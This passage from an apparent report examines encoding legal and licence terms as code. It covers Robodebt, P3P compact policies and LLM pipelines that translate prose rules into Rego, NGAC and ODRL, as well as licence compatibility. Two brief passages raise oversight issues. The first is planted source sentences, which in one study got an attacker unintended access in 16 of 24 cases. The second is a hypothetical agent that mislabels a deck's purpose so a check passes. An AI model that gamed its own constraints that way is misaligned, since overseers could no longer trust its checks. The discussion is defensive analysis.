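The researchers tested the finished tools on invented debtors with several kinds of debt, and compared the tools' questions about hardship with the courts' two tests. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice, and they tended to apply a harsher standard than the law requires. Adding a law student did not solve the problem, and the participants didn't recognise the errors in their own tools.

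Recordings of the sessions help explain this. The computer scientists considered the task simple and spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. Many looked up single words out of the context of the statute. One searched for "dependents", found pages about tax and did not realise that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. Another pair decided that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One of them remarked that this "doesn't seem right", but they trusted their reading of the text over their common sense.

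The participants were students who worked for about three hours, including a warm-up exercise, so their results are weak evidence about a company that has refined its tax software for decades. Escher and colleagues compare the setting to legal hackathons and small non-profits. Someone who encodes a website's terms in an afternoon would be working under similar conditions.

Overly strict errors are particularly hard to detect in licensing. If a tool wrongly tells the consultant that a photograph is off limits, the consultant picks another one and never learns of the mistake. The photographer loses a credited use and doesn't learn of it either.

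Code can also introduce rules that no legislator wrote. Escher and colleagues recount that Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in none of the relevant laws or official guidance.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did the most damage of the failures described here. It compared welfare recipients' records with their tax data and billed people it flagged as overpaid. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

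Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Both periods fall in the same tax year, which starts in July. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the student's income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would count that amount as income for each fortnight on benefits, when the student actually earned nothing. The student would then have to disprove the resulting debt.

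The scheme's arithmetic was correct, but it applied an unlawful rule. In 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. According to Witt and colleagues, the government had raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

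Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as inadvertent. Later assessments that Escher and colleagues cite put more of the blame on officials who wanted to be "tough on welfare" and save money. Those motives may also explain why the system received so little testing. Either way, better programming would not have prevented the harm, because a program that perfectly implemented the averaging rule would have sent out the same bills.

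The software applied its misreading of the rule to everyone it flagged, whereas a human official who made the same mistake might have caused a few hundred false debts before somebody objected. An AI company would create the same problem for licences if it encoded "noncommercial" as "the user is not a company". All its agents would refuse to use noncommercial material in a business's free neighbourhood talk but allow it in a private seller's advertisement, and their decisions would look consistent.

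### P3P and the codes that websites copied

The closest precedent for machine-readable usage terms is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002. It let a website describe its privacy policy in a standard format, so that a browser could compare the policy with the user's preferences. According to the trade publication Digiday, the original plan was for browsers and websites to negotiate automatically over how much personal information a user would give in return for content. The designers dropped the negotiation and kept the machine-readable policy.

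A site could publish its policy in two forms. The full version was a detailed file. The compact version covered only cookies. The site sent it with a cookie as a string of three- or four-letter codes, such as FIN for financial information and TEL for telemarketing. Any site with a compact policy also had to publish a full one.

By default, versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or with one that the browser classified as unsatisfactory. Sites that depended on these cookies therefore had to send some codes, but nobody checked whether the codes were true.

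Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and looked for errors that a program could detect, such as codes that don't exist, missing information and contradictions. They found at least one error on 11,176 sites, or 34 per cent. A few large hosts inflated this figure, with tripod.com alone accounting for 23 per cent of the faulty policies. The share was 24 per cent when counted by domain name. But the true error rate was probably higher, because a policy can follow the format's rules and still be false.

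Many sites had simply copied codes that someone recommended for getting past the browser.

| Compact policy | Likely origin | Sites using it | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAO PSA OUR | Microsoft's own support website | 2,756 | Omits what data the site collects and how long it keeps it |
| NOI ADM DEV and eight more codes | A blog post on the O'Reilly website | 4,360 | Valid format, but the content was copied |
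| AMZN | amazon.com | Amazon | Not a P3P code |
| DSP LAW | facebook.com | Facebook | Covers only how disputes are resolved |

The two recommended strings account for more than a fifth of all the sites. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of the sites that used the blog's version and found a prose privacy policy on only 15. None of those policies properly matched the codes. In 2009, Facebook's whole compact policy was the meaningless code "HONK".

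These strings worked because Internet Explorer looked only for combinations of codes that it classified as bad. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check for missing required information. Under P3P's rules, leaving out a code counted as a statement that the site did not engage in the practice that code described, so a nearly empty policy amounted to a promise of excellent privacy. About 98 per cent of the faulty policies would have passed the browser's default filter.

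Stricter checks would have removed the obvious nonsense, but Leon and colleagues point out that sites might then have switched to false policies without detectable errors. A regulator could have punished false statements, and in 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that P3P policies were binding. But by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy. TRUSTe, a private certification scheme, had awarded its privacy seal to 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies contained errors.

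The detailed version of P3P had problems too. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2008), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, found that most P3P policies differed from the same site's prose policy. Ambiguity explained some of the differences, but in other cases the two versions had completely different meanings. Only 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches used P3P, and 21 per cent for shopping searches.

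P3P had little practical effect outside Internet Explorer and a rudimentary version in Mozilla's browser. Sites that took care to publish an accurate policy gained little from it, users saw little benefit, and other browser makers had no reason to implement it. W3C has since declared the standard obsolete.

A site that publishes both a formal policy and a prose one needs to say which one applies if they differ. P3P's designers made the full P3P file authoritative over the compact codes, but a visitor who had read only the prose could still be misled.

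### Which licence terms pass the same tests

Encoding has worked best for rules about facts that people already record, such as dates and amounts. Encoding also needs an authority that can settle unclear questions, enough similar cases to justify careful testing, and someone who will notice a wrong answer. Tax law usually meets all these conditions.

Standard licences do well on the test of number of cases. Lawyers and programmers could encode the licence on the consultant's photograph once, test the code thoroughly and reuse it for every picture under the same licence. Terms a photographer wrote for a single website don't justify that effort. Results on the other tests vary from term to term.

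| Term | Can someone record the facts? | Who can settle a doubtful case in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission ends on a stated date | Yes | Rarely necessary |
| Payment for each use | Yes, if someone counts the uses | The seller |
| Credit the creator | Mostly, though a program can't easily judge if a credit is reasonable | The creator |
| No automated access | Yes, once someone has decided what counts as automated | The site owner |
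| Noncommercial use only | Only after someone judges the main purpose | The rights holder, by permitting the use |
| Copyleft applies to works based on the program | Only after someone judges what counts as one work | All the copyright holders together, by permitting the use |

When a licence is unclear, the user can ask the owner for permission. If the photographer agrees by email to the consultant's business cards at the free talk, it no longer matters whether the talk is commercial. A taxpayer can't settle a doubt about section 121 by asking the legislature for an exemption. Permission is harder to get for a program with hundreds of contributors, since each may own part of the code.

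Licences also don't contain all the law that determines whether a use is allowed. Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false, which is safe only if the rules cover every way of reaching the conclusion. Sergot and colleagues warned that such completeness is notoriously hard to establish in law. For example, a photographer's licence doesn't list every lawful use of the photograph, because copyright law has its own exceptions, such as Australia's fair dealing. A program that contained only the licence would sometimes refuse uses that need no permission.

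Under P3P, a website gained from making its privacy policy look better than it was, whereas a photographer has little reason to publish a licence more generous than intended. Someone who reposts the picture without permission does have a reason to overstate what the licence allows, and so does anyone who wants to use the picture. An agent that mislabels the sales pitch to get the deck finished does what websites did when they sent "CAO PSA OUR" to keep their cookies. An encoded licence should therefore take the purpose from the consultant, who knows what the deck is for, and record who supplied that purpose.

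## Translating written terms into executable rules

A language model can draft an encoding in seconds, so even terms written for a single website could take little work to encode. Researchers have tested this mostly on access rules for hospitals, universities and conference software. These rules are short and rarely include conditions, so error rates are probably higher for real licences than in these tests.

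### One sentence through the pipeline

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates English access rules into Rego. One example is "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions, but they are not allowed to change them." The model first splits the sentence into two rules and replaces the pronouns with nouns. It then fills in six fields for each rule.

| Field | First rule | Second rule |
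|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow | Deny |
| Subject | Nurse | Nurse |
| Action | Read | Change |
| Resource | Prescription | Prescription |
| Condition | None | None |
| Purpose | None | None |

The tool compares the entries with the organisation's own list of valid roles, actions and resources. This catches a role that the model has invented, but not a wrong role that happens to be on the list. The model then writes the code, which could look like this without its header:

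```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "prescription"
    not deny
}

deny if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "change"
    input.resource.type == "prescription"
}
```

The line "not deny" gives the prohibition priority. The tool compiles the code and runs positive tests, such as checking that a nurse can read a prescription, and negative tests, such as checking that a nurse can't change one.

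Some systems add back-translation. They turn each finished rule back into an English sentence, such as "A nurse may not change a prescription", and a person or a model compares it with the original text.

The nurses' rule is easy to translate because it has no condition. A photographer's rule that "you may share my pictures for noncommercial purposes" does have one, and if the model leaves the condition field empty, the code will permit the consultant to use the pictures in a sales deck.

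### Four systems and four measures of success

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) later compared a pipeline of this kind with a single prompt. Two other studies translate sentences into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard that represents a policy as a graph of users, resources and the rules between them. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several commercial models that vote on difficult sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes its successor, NGAC-IR, in which a model only fills in a template and an ordinary compiler builds the policy.

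| System | Test texts | What counts as success | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose2Policy | 389 access rules that the tool accepted, out of 485 | The code compiles; compiled code passes the tests | 95.3% compile; of these, 82.2% pass positive and 98.9% pass negative tests | None |
| Structured pipeline | 372 rules from the same collection | The code compiles and passes a style check and both kinds of test | 50.3% | 15.3% with a single prompt |
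| Text2NGAC | 714 sentences from four collections | Exact match with an answer key | 97.3–99.6%, depending on the collection | 80.8–98.9% with one model |
| NGAC-IR | The same 714 sentences | The rules say what the sentence says, apart from minor problems | 95.7% | 83.9–90.3% for other systems |

Prose2Policy's 98.9 per cent pass rate on negative tests is weak evidence that its generated code is correct, because code that refused every request would pass them all. The positive tests are more informative. Of the original 485 rules, 305 (63 per cent) led to code that compiled and passed the positive tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on these tests to badly generated tests rather than bad code.

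The structured pipeline more than tripled the single prompt's score, mainly because the single prompt returned code for only 77 of the 372 rules. On those 77, the pipeline succeeded on 90.9 per cent and the single prompt on 74.0 per cent. The pipeline produced 130 more successful policies overall, 117 of them for rules on which the single prompt had returned nothing. In practice, someone using a single prompt would presumably ask again if it returned no code.

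The pipeline also rejected 166 of the 372 rules because it could not identify who may do what to which resource. The researchers had selected these rules because human annotators had identified all three. Rejecting a rule is safer than guessing, but someone still has to encode it.

### Valid code with the wrong meaning

A compiler checks whether code follows the language's grammar, and it has no access to what the author of the sentence meant. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list four mistakes that compile without complaint:

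- The model translates a prohibition into a default refusal with no active "deny" rule. The code refuses the request until somebody adds a broader permission, and then nothing overrides that permission.
- It drops a qualifier, such as "for their team".
- It turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.
- It leaves out the default refusal. Rego then returns no answer for an unmatched request, which some applications may treat as a yes.

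The single prompt got five of eight prohibitions wrong, and the pipeline got one wrong. *Reparo* (2026), a study of policies generated for 228 code repositories, therefore reports how many policies the policy language's validator accepts separately from how often the policies produce the expected decisions.

Tests can catch a misreading only if they are not based on it. The structured pipeline derives its tests from the same template as its code. It also finds the conditions in the finished code and adds any missing values to the positive tests so that they meet those conditions. If the model encoded "noncommercial" as "educational", the pipeline would add an educational purpose to the positive test, and the wrong code would pass. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not establish that the code means the same as the sentence.

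Two of the pipeline's checks compare the code with the original sentence. One looks for phrases such as "their own records" and checks that the code contains a condition on ownership. The other looks for words such as "pending" and checks for a condition on status. The single prompt left out three of five ownership conditions and four of nine status conditions, while the pipeline left out none. These samples are small, but the approach would suit licences. A program could search a photographer's terms for "noncommercial" or "with credit" and reject any encoding that lacks a matching condition.

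### What Text2NGAC's five tests missed

Text2NGAC runs five tests on its finished graph:

1. Every sentence must have produced something in the graph, and every rule must come from a sentence.
2. Each rule must link the right kinds of things, such as a group of users to a resource.
3. No two rules may allow and forbid the same access.
4. Every automatic duty must have a trigger and a response.
5. No rule may appear twice.

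To measure how well the tests work, Habib and colleagues damaged correct graphs, for instance by deleting or reversing a rule. The tests caught 99.7 per cent of 918 such errors. But they had designed each kind of damage to trigger one of the tests, so they also inserted four kinds of error that resembled the system's real mistakes. The tests caught at least 96.7 per cent of each of three kinds, but only 11 of 120 (9.2 per cent) of the fourth.

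In that fourth kind, a rule names too broad a resource. For example, a sentence might concern only a patient's medical ID, while the rule covers the patient's whole record, which also contains a password and a security question. The rule comes from a real sentence, links a valid group to a valid resource, contradicts nothing and appears once. It passes all five tests because they check only how the graph is built. The equivalent for a licence would be encoding permission for one photograph as permission for the whole album.

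The missed error is also the most dangerous of the four because it usually grants access that nobody intended. A simple extra check caught 114 of the 120 cases by looking for a narrower resource in the original sentence, but it also flagged 2.3 to 5.3 per cent of correct rules.

Text2NGAC's accuracy also depends on familiar wording. The researchers paraphrased some of the sentences without changing their meaning and tested a single model on them. Its accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points, depending on the collection, even when synonyms counted as correct. The full system lost about 8 points on 38 sentences, but that sample is too small to rule out no loss or a loss of 20 points. A photographer's licence that avoids standard legal phrases would test the system in a similar way.

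### A template and an ordinary compiler

In NGAC-IR, the model fills in a template for each source sentence instead of writing policy code. The template records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A formal grammar restricts which word fragments the model can produce, so its answer always fits the template. A deterministic compiler then builds the graph and links every rule to the sentence it came from.

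The grammar made all 714 answers compile, including the 32 that had failed without it. It fixed these syntax errors but hardly changed the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key, which rose from 44.1 to 44.5 per cent.

Habib and colleagues argue that exact matching against an answer key is a poor measure, because two careful people can name the same resource differently. They marked each system's output against the original sentences, without knowing which system had produced it, and found 31 errors for NGAC-IR and 70 for Text2NGAC. Text2NGAC's output differed from the answer key on only 7 sentences, so about 60 of its answers matched the key but were marked wrong under the new method. Part of the difference comes from a convention in the new marking guide, which treats "the doctor is presented with a list" as a permission to view the list.

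The 95.7 per cent is less reassuring for rules that a program will enforce, because it includes answers with minor problems. One such problem is a resource name that is too general, as in the patient's record. Only 77.0 per cent of NGAC-IR's answers had no problems, though none of the other systems exceeded 73.0 per cent. The researchers also marked their own system, with help from a language model, and marked everything only once.

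A correct rule can lose its condition when a program exports it. NIST's reference software for NGAC cannot check conditions, so a plain export would have made 98 of 715 permissions apply unconditionally. The researchers recommend a stricter export that withholds conditional permissions and leaves the application to handle them. Almost every permission in a Creative Commons licence has a condition, so a strict export to that software would withhold nearly all of them.

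### Translating licences into ODRL

Work on ODRL is closer to licences. Revel (2023) tried to translate licence texts by first turning each sentence into a graph of its meaning. More recent systems use language models throughout. *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) splits the job between several agents. One copies cross-referenced clauses into the places that refer to them, another separates independent policies, and a third writes the ODRL. A validator returns any formal errors for correction, up to eight times. A small, specially trained model lists the parties, assets, actions and other points the policy must contain, and the writing agent checks its draft against the list.

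The researchers built 770 test cases from 70 originals, some of them based on Creative Commons licences. They compared their system with the method in *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025), whose test set had 12 cases. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Form, earlier method | Form, AgentODRL | Meaning, earlier method | Meaning, AgentODRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.08 | 99.89 | 92.00 | 97.93 |
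| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.83 | 99.36 | 88.93 | 96.43 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 88.40 | 92.01 | 56.23 | 72.35 |

The smallest model got most of the form right but lost more than a quarter of the meaning. For GPT-4.1, adding the validator raised its form score from 93.47 to 99.89 but its meaning score by only 0.15 points. The gain in meaning came almost entirely from the list of required points and was largest for clauses that depend on other clauses, where GPT-4.1's score rose from 78.97 to 96.40.

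These averages don't give the share of policies that are entirely right. The score for form is

(1 − errors ÷ number of formal constraints) × 100

so a policy with one error out of 100 constraints scores 99, even if a program would reject it. The score for meaning is an average over separate points. If a licence has ten points and the encoding omits only "noncommercial", it scores 90 and permits the sales deck.

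The scoring also relies on language models. One model extracts the points from the prose and two others grade the policy against them, so a condition that the first model misses cannot lower the score. Another model produced the 700 additional cases by changing the names and circumstances in the originals, and the researchers made the small model's training examples the same way. The system may therefore do worse on terms with an unfamiliar structure.

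Standard licences can be translated once and the translation reused. In *Extracting licence information from web resources with a Large Language Model*, Daga, Carvalho and Morales Tirado used a model only to recognise which known licence a web page mentions, then linked the page to an existing ODRL description of that licence. In a catalogue of music resources, 313 entries had no specific licence, and the method found one for 38 of them.

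Daga and colleagues judged the linking step correct in 104 of 115 cases. In 66 of those, the right answer was that no listed licence applied. In the other 49 cases, the model was right in 38, or 78 per cent. In one failure, it assigned a Creative Commons licence to each organisation named in the extracted text, including the Library of Congress and Facebook. The model was GPT-3.5, so a current one would probably do better. The researchers also counted links to the wrong version of a licence as correct, but an agent should not accept these because the versions have different texts.

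### When a model writes its own constraint

The circularity objection is that a model can write its own mistakes into the rule meant to constrain it. Suppose the consultant's agent translates the photographer's terms into code, and a separate program blocks whatever the code forbids. If the agent has misread the terms, the program will enforce the misreading, and an audit against the code will find no breach.

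*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) holds that the agent planning a task is not an inherently trusted decision-maker. Its proposed actions need checking against what the user delegated. An agent that drafts the rules for that check regains some of the influence the check was meant to remove. Human encoders also misread terms, as the differences between the three coders of Australia's Copyright Act suggest, but they are not usually the ones the licence will restrain.

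Back-translation has the most evidence of the methods for catching translation errors. In NGAC-IR, a program uses a fixed template to turn each rule back into English, and a judge, a separate call to a language model, decides whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simple checks that don't use a model catch cases with no rule to judge. Together, the judge and the checks flagged 75 of the 714 sentences, including 26 of the 31 errors. They also caught 109 of the 120 overly broad rules from the Text2NGAC experiment.

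Back-translation was much worse at detecting missing conditions. NGAC-IR dropped a condition from four sentences, and the check missed three of these omissions. This may be because a sentence permitting noncommercial sharing does, in a sense, state that people may share. A judge for licences should therefore also check whether the rule leaves out any limit in the sentence.

The English version also needs checking if a model writes it freely. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), one model described formal rules in prose and another compared the description with the rules. A description of only three rules scored 90 per cent because the first model had merged two overlapping rules. NGAC-IR's fixed sentence patterns avoid that mistake.

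A separate model might not share the first one's blind spots. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy suggest having different models write the policy and its tests to reduce the risk of "correlated errors", but they have not tested this. Habib and colleagues tried a judge from another model family, and the check found 24 of the 31 errors, compared with 26 when the judge was the same model that had filled in the template. Using both judges raised the total to only 27. This is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because 17 of the 26 errors were of a single kind that the simple checks mostly caught, which left only about nine on which the judges could differ.

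Neither a second model nor back-translation helps when an attacker has planted sentences in the source text, because a rule that faithfully translates a planted sentence matches its source. In the Text2NGAC study, the researchers added 24 malicious sentences to a document, and the system produced the access the attacker wanted in 16 cases.

Pre-approved templates remove more of the circularity, because the agent only has to identify the licence and supply the facts. Daga and colleagues showed that the linking is feasible, but their error rate was too high for an agent to rely on it unchecked. A person can check a licence's name much faster than a new set of rules. Terms that a photographer has written for a single website have no such template.

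For those terms, a person can approve the rule before the agent starts. NGAC-IR's design would keep this manageable because a reviewer would see only one sentence in ten. If the reviewer corrected every flagged problem, 5 errors and 109 minor problems would remain. But the researchers did not test any reviewers, and the students who built the bankruptcy tools did not notice their own mistakes.

The consultant has only a few terms to approve and knows what the deck is for. The agent should show the photographer's original sentence beside the proposed rule, such as "You may share this picture for noncommercial purposes if you credit the photographer. Your sales deck is commercial, so this rule forbids it." The consultant could then spot a missing condition without reading code, but also has a reason to approve a generous reading.

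## How licences combine and how often they conflict

If an agent combines the noncommercial photograph and GPL code in a single program, nobody may lawfully distribute the result, even if the agent understood both licences. Such conflicts arise when one owner's terms for the combined work forbid what another owner's terms require.

### Which licences the result may carry

When someone makes a new work out of existing ones, each input licence allows a certain set of licences for the new work. The combination is lawful only if those sets have at least one member in common. If S₁ to Sₙ are the sets, the condition is:

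S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ≠ ∅

Meeting this condition isn't enough by itself, since the user still has to give credit, keep notices and so on.

Suppose the consultant asks the agent to blend two photographs into one picture for the free neighbourhood talk. The first photograph is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (BY-SA) and the second under Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike (BY-NC-SA), both version 4.0. Share-alike is Creative Commons' form of copyleft. Anyone who shares an adaptation of the first photograph must license it under BY-SA or one of the two licences Creative Commons has approved as compatible, the Free Art License and version 3 of the GPL. An adaptation of the second must be under BY-NC-SA, for which Creative Commons has approved no alternative. Later versions of the same licences are also allowed, but they don't resolve the conflict.

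- First photograph: {BY-SA, Free Art License, GPL}
- Second photograph: {BY-NC-SA}

The consultant could obey either licence alone, but no licence for the blended picture satisfies both. Releasing it under the stricter BY-NC-SA would break the first photographer's terms. Offering it under both licences would break the second photographer's terms, because anyone could then choose BY-SA and sell the picture.

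The conflict disappears if the agent leaves the photographs unaltered and puts them on separate slides. The share-alike clauses apply only to adaptations, so each picture keeps its own licence.

| What the consultant does | Is there a share-alike conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blends the pictures for the talk but never shares the blend | No, the clauses apply only on sharing | Allowed |
| Shows the blended picture at the free talk | Yes | Not allowed |
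| Shows the pictures on separate slides at the free talk | No | Allowed, with credits |
| Puts the separate slides in the sales deck | No | Not allowed, because the second picture is noncommercial |

A program therefore can't determine whether the two licences are compatible from their names alone. It also needs information about what the agent did with the pictures and whether copyright law treats that as an adaptation. Under the Creative Commons licences, setting music to moving images always creates an adaptation. For most other combinations, whether the result is an adaptation depends on copyright law, which differs between countries.

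Either photographer can also remove the conflict by agreeing to a different licence for the blended picture.

### Three licences that fit only in pairs

An agent that combines three or more inputs can find no conflict between any two of their licences and still produce something that nobody may share. Suppose the first input's licence allows the result to be released only under licence a or b, the second only under b or c, and the third only under a or c. Each pair has one option in common, but no option is allowed by all three.

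This could happen if each owner required one particular clause in the licence of the result. Say the first owner requires a duty to give credit, the second a patent permission and the third a duty to publish source code. If only three suitable licences exist, the choice could look like this:

| Licence for the result | Credit | Patent permission | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
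| b | Yes | Yes | No |
| c | No | Yes | Yes |

Each licence meets two owners' terms but not the third's. A lawyer could write a fourth licence with all three clauses, but it could be used only if the input licences permit a new one. Share-alike licences don't, because they permit only the licences they list.

Real licences restrict different things, so they can't be ranked in a single order from loosest to strictest. If they could, and each input were compatible with every licence from some point upwards, checking pairs would be enough because the strictest input would determine the result.

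An agent can avoid the problem by starting with the set of licences that the first item allows and removing those that each further item rules out. For 30 items this takes 29 steps, whereas checking all pairs takes 435 comparisons and can still miss a conflict. An empty set shows immediately that the agent has to replace an item.

An agent needs to reconcile conflicting terms only when they apply to the same piece of work. For instance, the web frameworks Django and Flask have conflicting rules for contributors, but an agent can follow each project's rules when it works on that project.

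### Logic, lattices and licences that cannot be ranked

One way to formalise these calculations is deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. O(x) means that x is obligatory. Let s stand for offering the blended picture under BY-SA. If we ignore the two approved alternatives, the licences of the two photographs contain these rules:

adapted ∧ shared → O(s)

adapted ∧ shared → O(¬s)

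The first rule comes from BY-SA and the second from BY-NC-SA. In standard deontic logic, s and its opposite can't both be obligatory, so a program that derives both obligations can report a conflict. If the pictures are on separate slides, "adapted" is false, so neither rule applies and there is no conflict.

In several papers from 2012 and 2013, Serena Villata, Fabien Gandon, Antonino Rotolo and Guido Governatori used deontic logic to compose a licence for data from several sources. *One License to Compose Them All* (2013) offers the publisher a choice of strategies.

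| Strategy | What the composite licence contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | Every clause found in at least one input licence | One owner's permission for commercial use could cover another owner's data |
| "And" | Only clauses found in all the input licences | A duty to give credit disappears if one input doesn't require it |
| Most constraining | The strictest clause on each point | The result may be stricter than a share-alike licence accepts |

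The third strategy is the safest, but it fails for the two photographs. Combining their strictest clauses gives BY-NC-SA, which the first photographer's licence doesn't allow. Combining clauses works when the owners care only about the terms of the new licence, but a share-alike owner also cares which licence it is.

In *Modelling the Compatibility of Licenses*, Moreau, Serrano-Alvarado and colleagues (2019) built this distinction into a model called CaLi. Each licence in the model gives every action a status, such as permitted, required or prohibited, and the model orders these statuses by strictness. One licence is at least as strict as another if its status for every action is at least as strict as the other's. The licences then form a lattice, an ordering in which, for any two licences, there is a least strict licence among those at least as strict as both.

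In a lattice, comparing licences by strictness alone never produces a conflict, because there is always a licence strict enough for the combined work, even if it prohibits everything. CaLi therefore adds constraints, for example that a share-alike licence is compatible only with itself. For the two photographs, the lattice would give BY-NC-SA, but this constraint would rule it out.

Oderinwale and colleagues, who used three models to compare 93 licences in pairs, count one licence as more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. For example, plain Attribution is more permissive than Attribution-NonCommercial. Attribution-NonCommercial and Attribution-ShareAlike can't be ranked because each allows something the other forbids. Attribution-ShareAlike allows people to sell copies of a photograph, and Attribution-NonCommercial allows them to give away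 an adaptation under a noncommercial licence.

Estimates of how many pairs can't be ranked vary widely. The main analysis found 838 of 4,278 pairs unrankable, or 20 per cent, but a different prompt and model gave 3,718, or 87 per cent. In a run with one prompt, GPT-5.5 classed 79 per cent of pairs as unrankable and Qwen 3.5 classed 34 per cent. Their rankings still mostly agreed, because the models had to rank every pair before judging whether it could be ranked. Each pair has only one right answer under the definition, so much of this variation must come from the models and prompts.

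Oderinwale and colleagues also warn that ranking licences by strictness doesn't settle whether they are compatible. Putting a looser licence on the result may break no rule, while a stricter one may break a share-alike clause, as with the blended picture.

### What counts as a conflict

Published conflict rates for software range from 0.6 to 73 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define a conflict.

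*Small Changes, Big Trouble* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of combining software. Either the new project's licence covers every part, or the project has its own licence while each component keeps its original one. In the second case, for example, a project under the permissive MIT licence can use a library under the LGPL, a less restrictive version of the GPL designed for libraries. The library stays under the LGPL and the rest of the project stays under MIT.

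Many studies use a simpler rule, under which a project's licence must be the same as or stricter than those of its components. That rule would flag the MIT project, and Xu and colleagues argue that it produces many false alarms when one package merely depends on another. LiDetector, a tool that follows the rule, found conflicts in 72.9 per cent of 1,846 GitHub projects.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* applies a similar rule to AI software. Its researchers traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to the 3,988 models they use and to 708 datasets behind those models. They found 68,778 supply chains, of which 35,726 (52 per cent) contained a conflict. They compared neighbouring licences on 23 terms and counted a conflict if the downstream licence, the one closer to the finished application, was looser on any term. They treated any right a licence didn't mention as refused and any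 duty it didn't mention as optional.

Most of the conflicts between code and models are less worrying than readers might assume from the total. At least 62 per cent involve a missing licence, and another 23 per cent involve only MIT and Apache 2.0, two permissive licences that developers routinely use together. MIT code that uses an Apache model counts as a conflict, and so does Apache code that uses an MIT model, because under this rule any two licences conflict in both directions if each is looser than the other on some term.

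The study even counts an Apache model trained on CC0 data as a conflict, although CC0 is a waiver in which the owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows. This is probably because CC0 does not waive patent rights. Conflicts with datasets also exist only if a model inherits the conditions of its training data, which is an unsettled legal question.

A missing licence matters more for a model than for the code that uses it. If a model has no licence, an application's developer may have no permission to copy it. In the most common conflict, the model is under Apache 2.0 and the code that uses it has no licence. The code's author had permission to use the model, but may have failed to pass on the model's notices.

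Oderinwale and colleagues applied their ranking to 9.3 million packages in five collections of reusable code. They counted a violation whenever a package had a more permissive licence than something it depended on. For example, they counted one for Requests, a popular Python package under Apache 2.0, because it depends on Certifi, a package under the Mozilla Public License. That combination is probably lawful, though, because the Mozilla licence's copyleft covers only files under that licence.

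| Study | What the researchers checked | What counted as a conflict | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDetector | GitHub projects | A component's licence is stricter than the project's | 72.9% of projects |
| *Hidden Licensing Risks* | Chains of code, models and datasets | Any of 23 terms is looser downstream | 52% of chains |
| Oderinwale and colleagues | Dependencies between packages | The downstream licence ranks as more permissive | 12.3–57.4% of dependencies, depending on the collection |
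| Xu and colleagues | Python packages that depend on packages with altered or custom licences | The licences clash even if each component keeps its own | 10.7% of those packages |

These rates also have different denominators. If each dependency had an independent 1 per cent chance of conflicting, 63 per cent of projects with 100 dependencies would contain at least one conflict.

Even within a single collection, the conflict rate can depend heavily on how a conflict is defined. In Maven, a collection of Java packages, Oderinwale and colleagues found violations in 46.9 per cent of dependencies. MIT packages that depend on Apache 2.0 packages account for 68 per cent of these violations, and without them the rate would fall to about 15 per cent. In npm, the main collection for JavaScript, 12.6 per cent of dependencies were violations under the ranking, and another 39.8 per cent could not be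 ranked. An earlier study, which Xu and colleagues cite, put npm's incompatibility rate at 0.6 per cent.

*Catch the Butterfly* (2024) labelled the terms of 453 licences from the SPDX register to make such comparisons more reliable. It included conflicts caused by copyleft and sorted all the conflicts into three main types. When it re-examined npm with these labels, it reached different conclusions from earlier work.

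The most useful estimate for an agent writing code is probably an earlier one for Python, which allows components to keep their own licences. Some members of Xu and colleagues' team produced it, and they found licence conflicts in 7.3 per cent of package releases. Most of the conflicts came from indirect dependencies, the packages that a package's dependencies need. An agent that checked only the packages it chose would miss these conflicts.

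### Altered licences behind familiar names

A compatibility table works only if the licence is the one it appears to be. Xu and colleagues found licence files for 5,990 of the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. Most of the texts differed slightly from the standard version, usually in ways that made no legal difference. About 2 per cent of the packages had substantive changes or a custom licence.

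The package usd-core uses a licence based on Apache 2.0 with a different section on trademarks. Another package, cuda-python, has a custom licence from the chipmaker Nvidia that forbids modification and redistribution. Packages with modified or custom licences like these are rare, but 10.7 per cent of the packages that depend on them have an incompatible licence.

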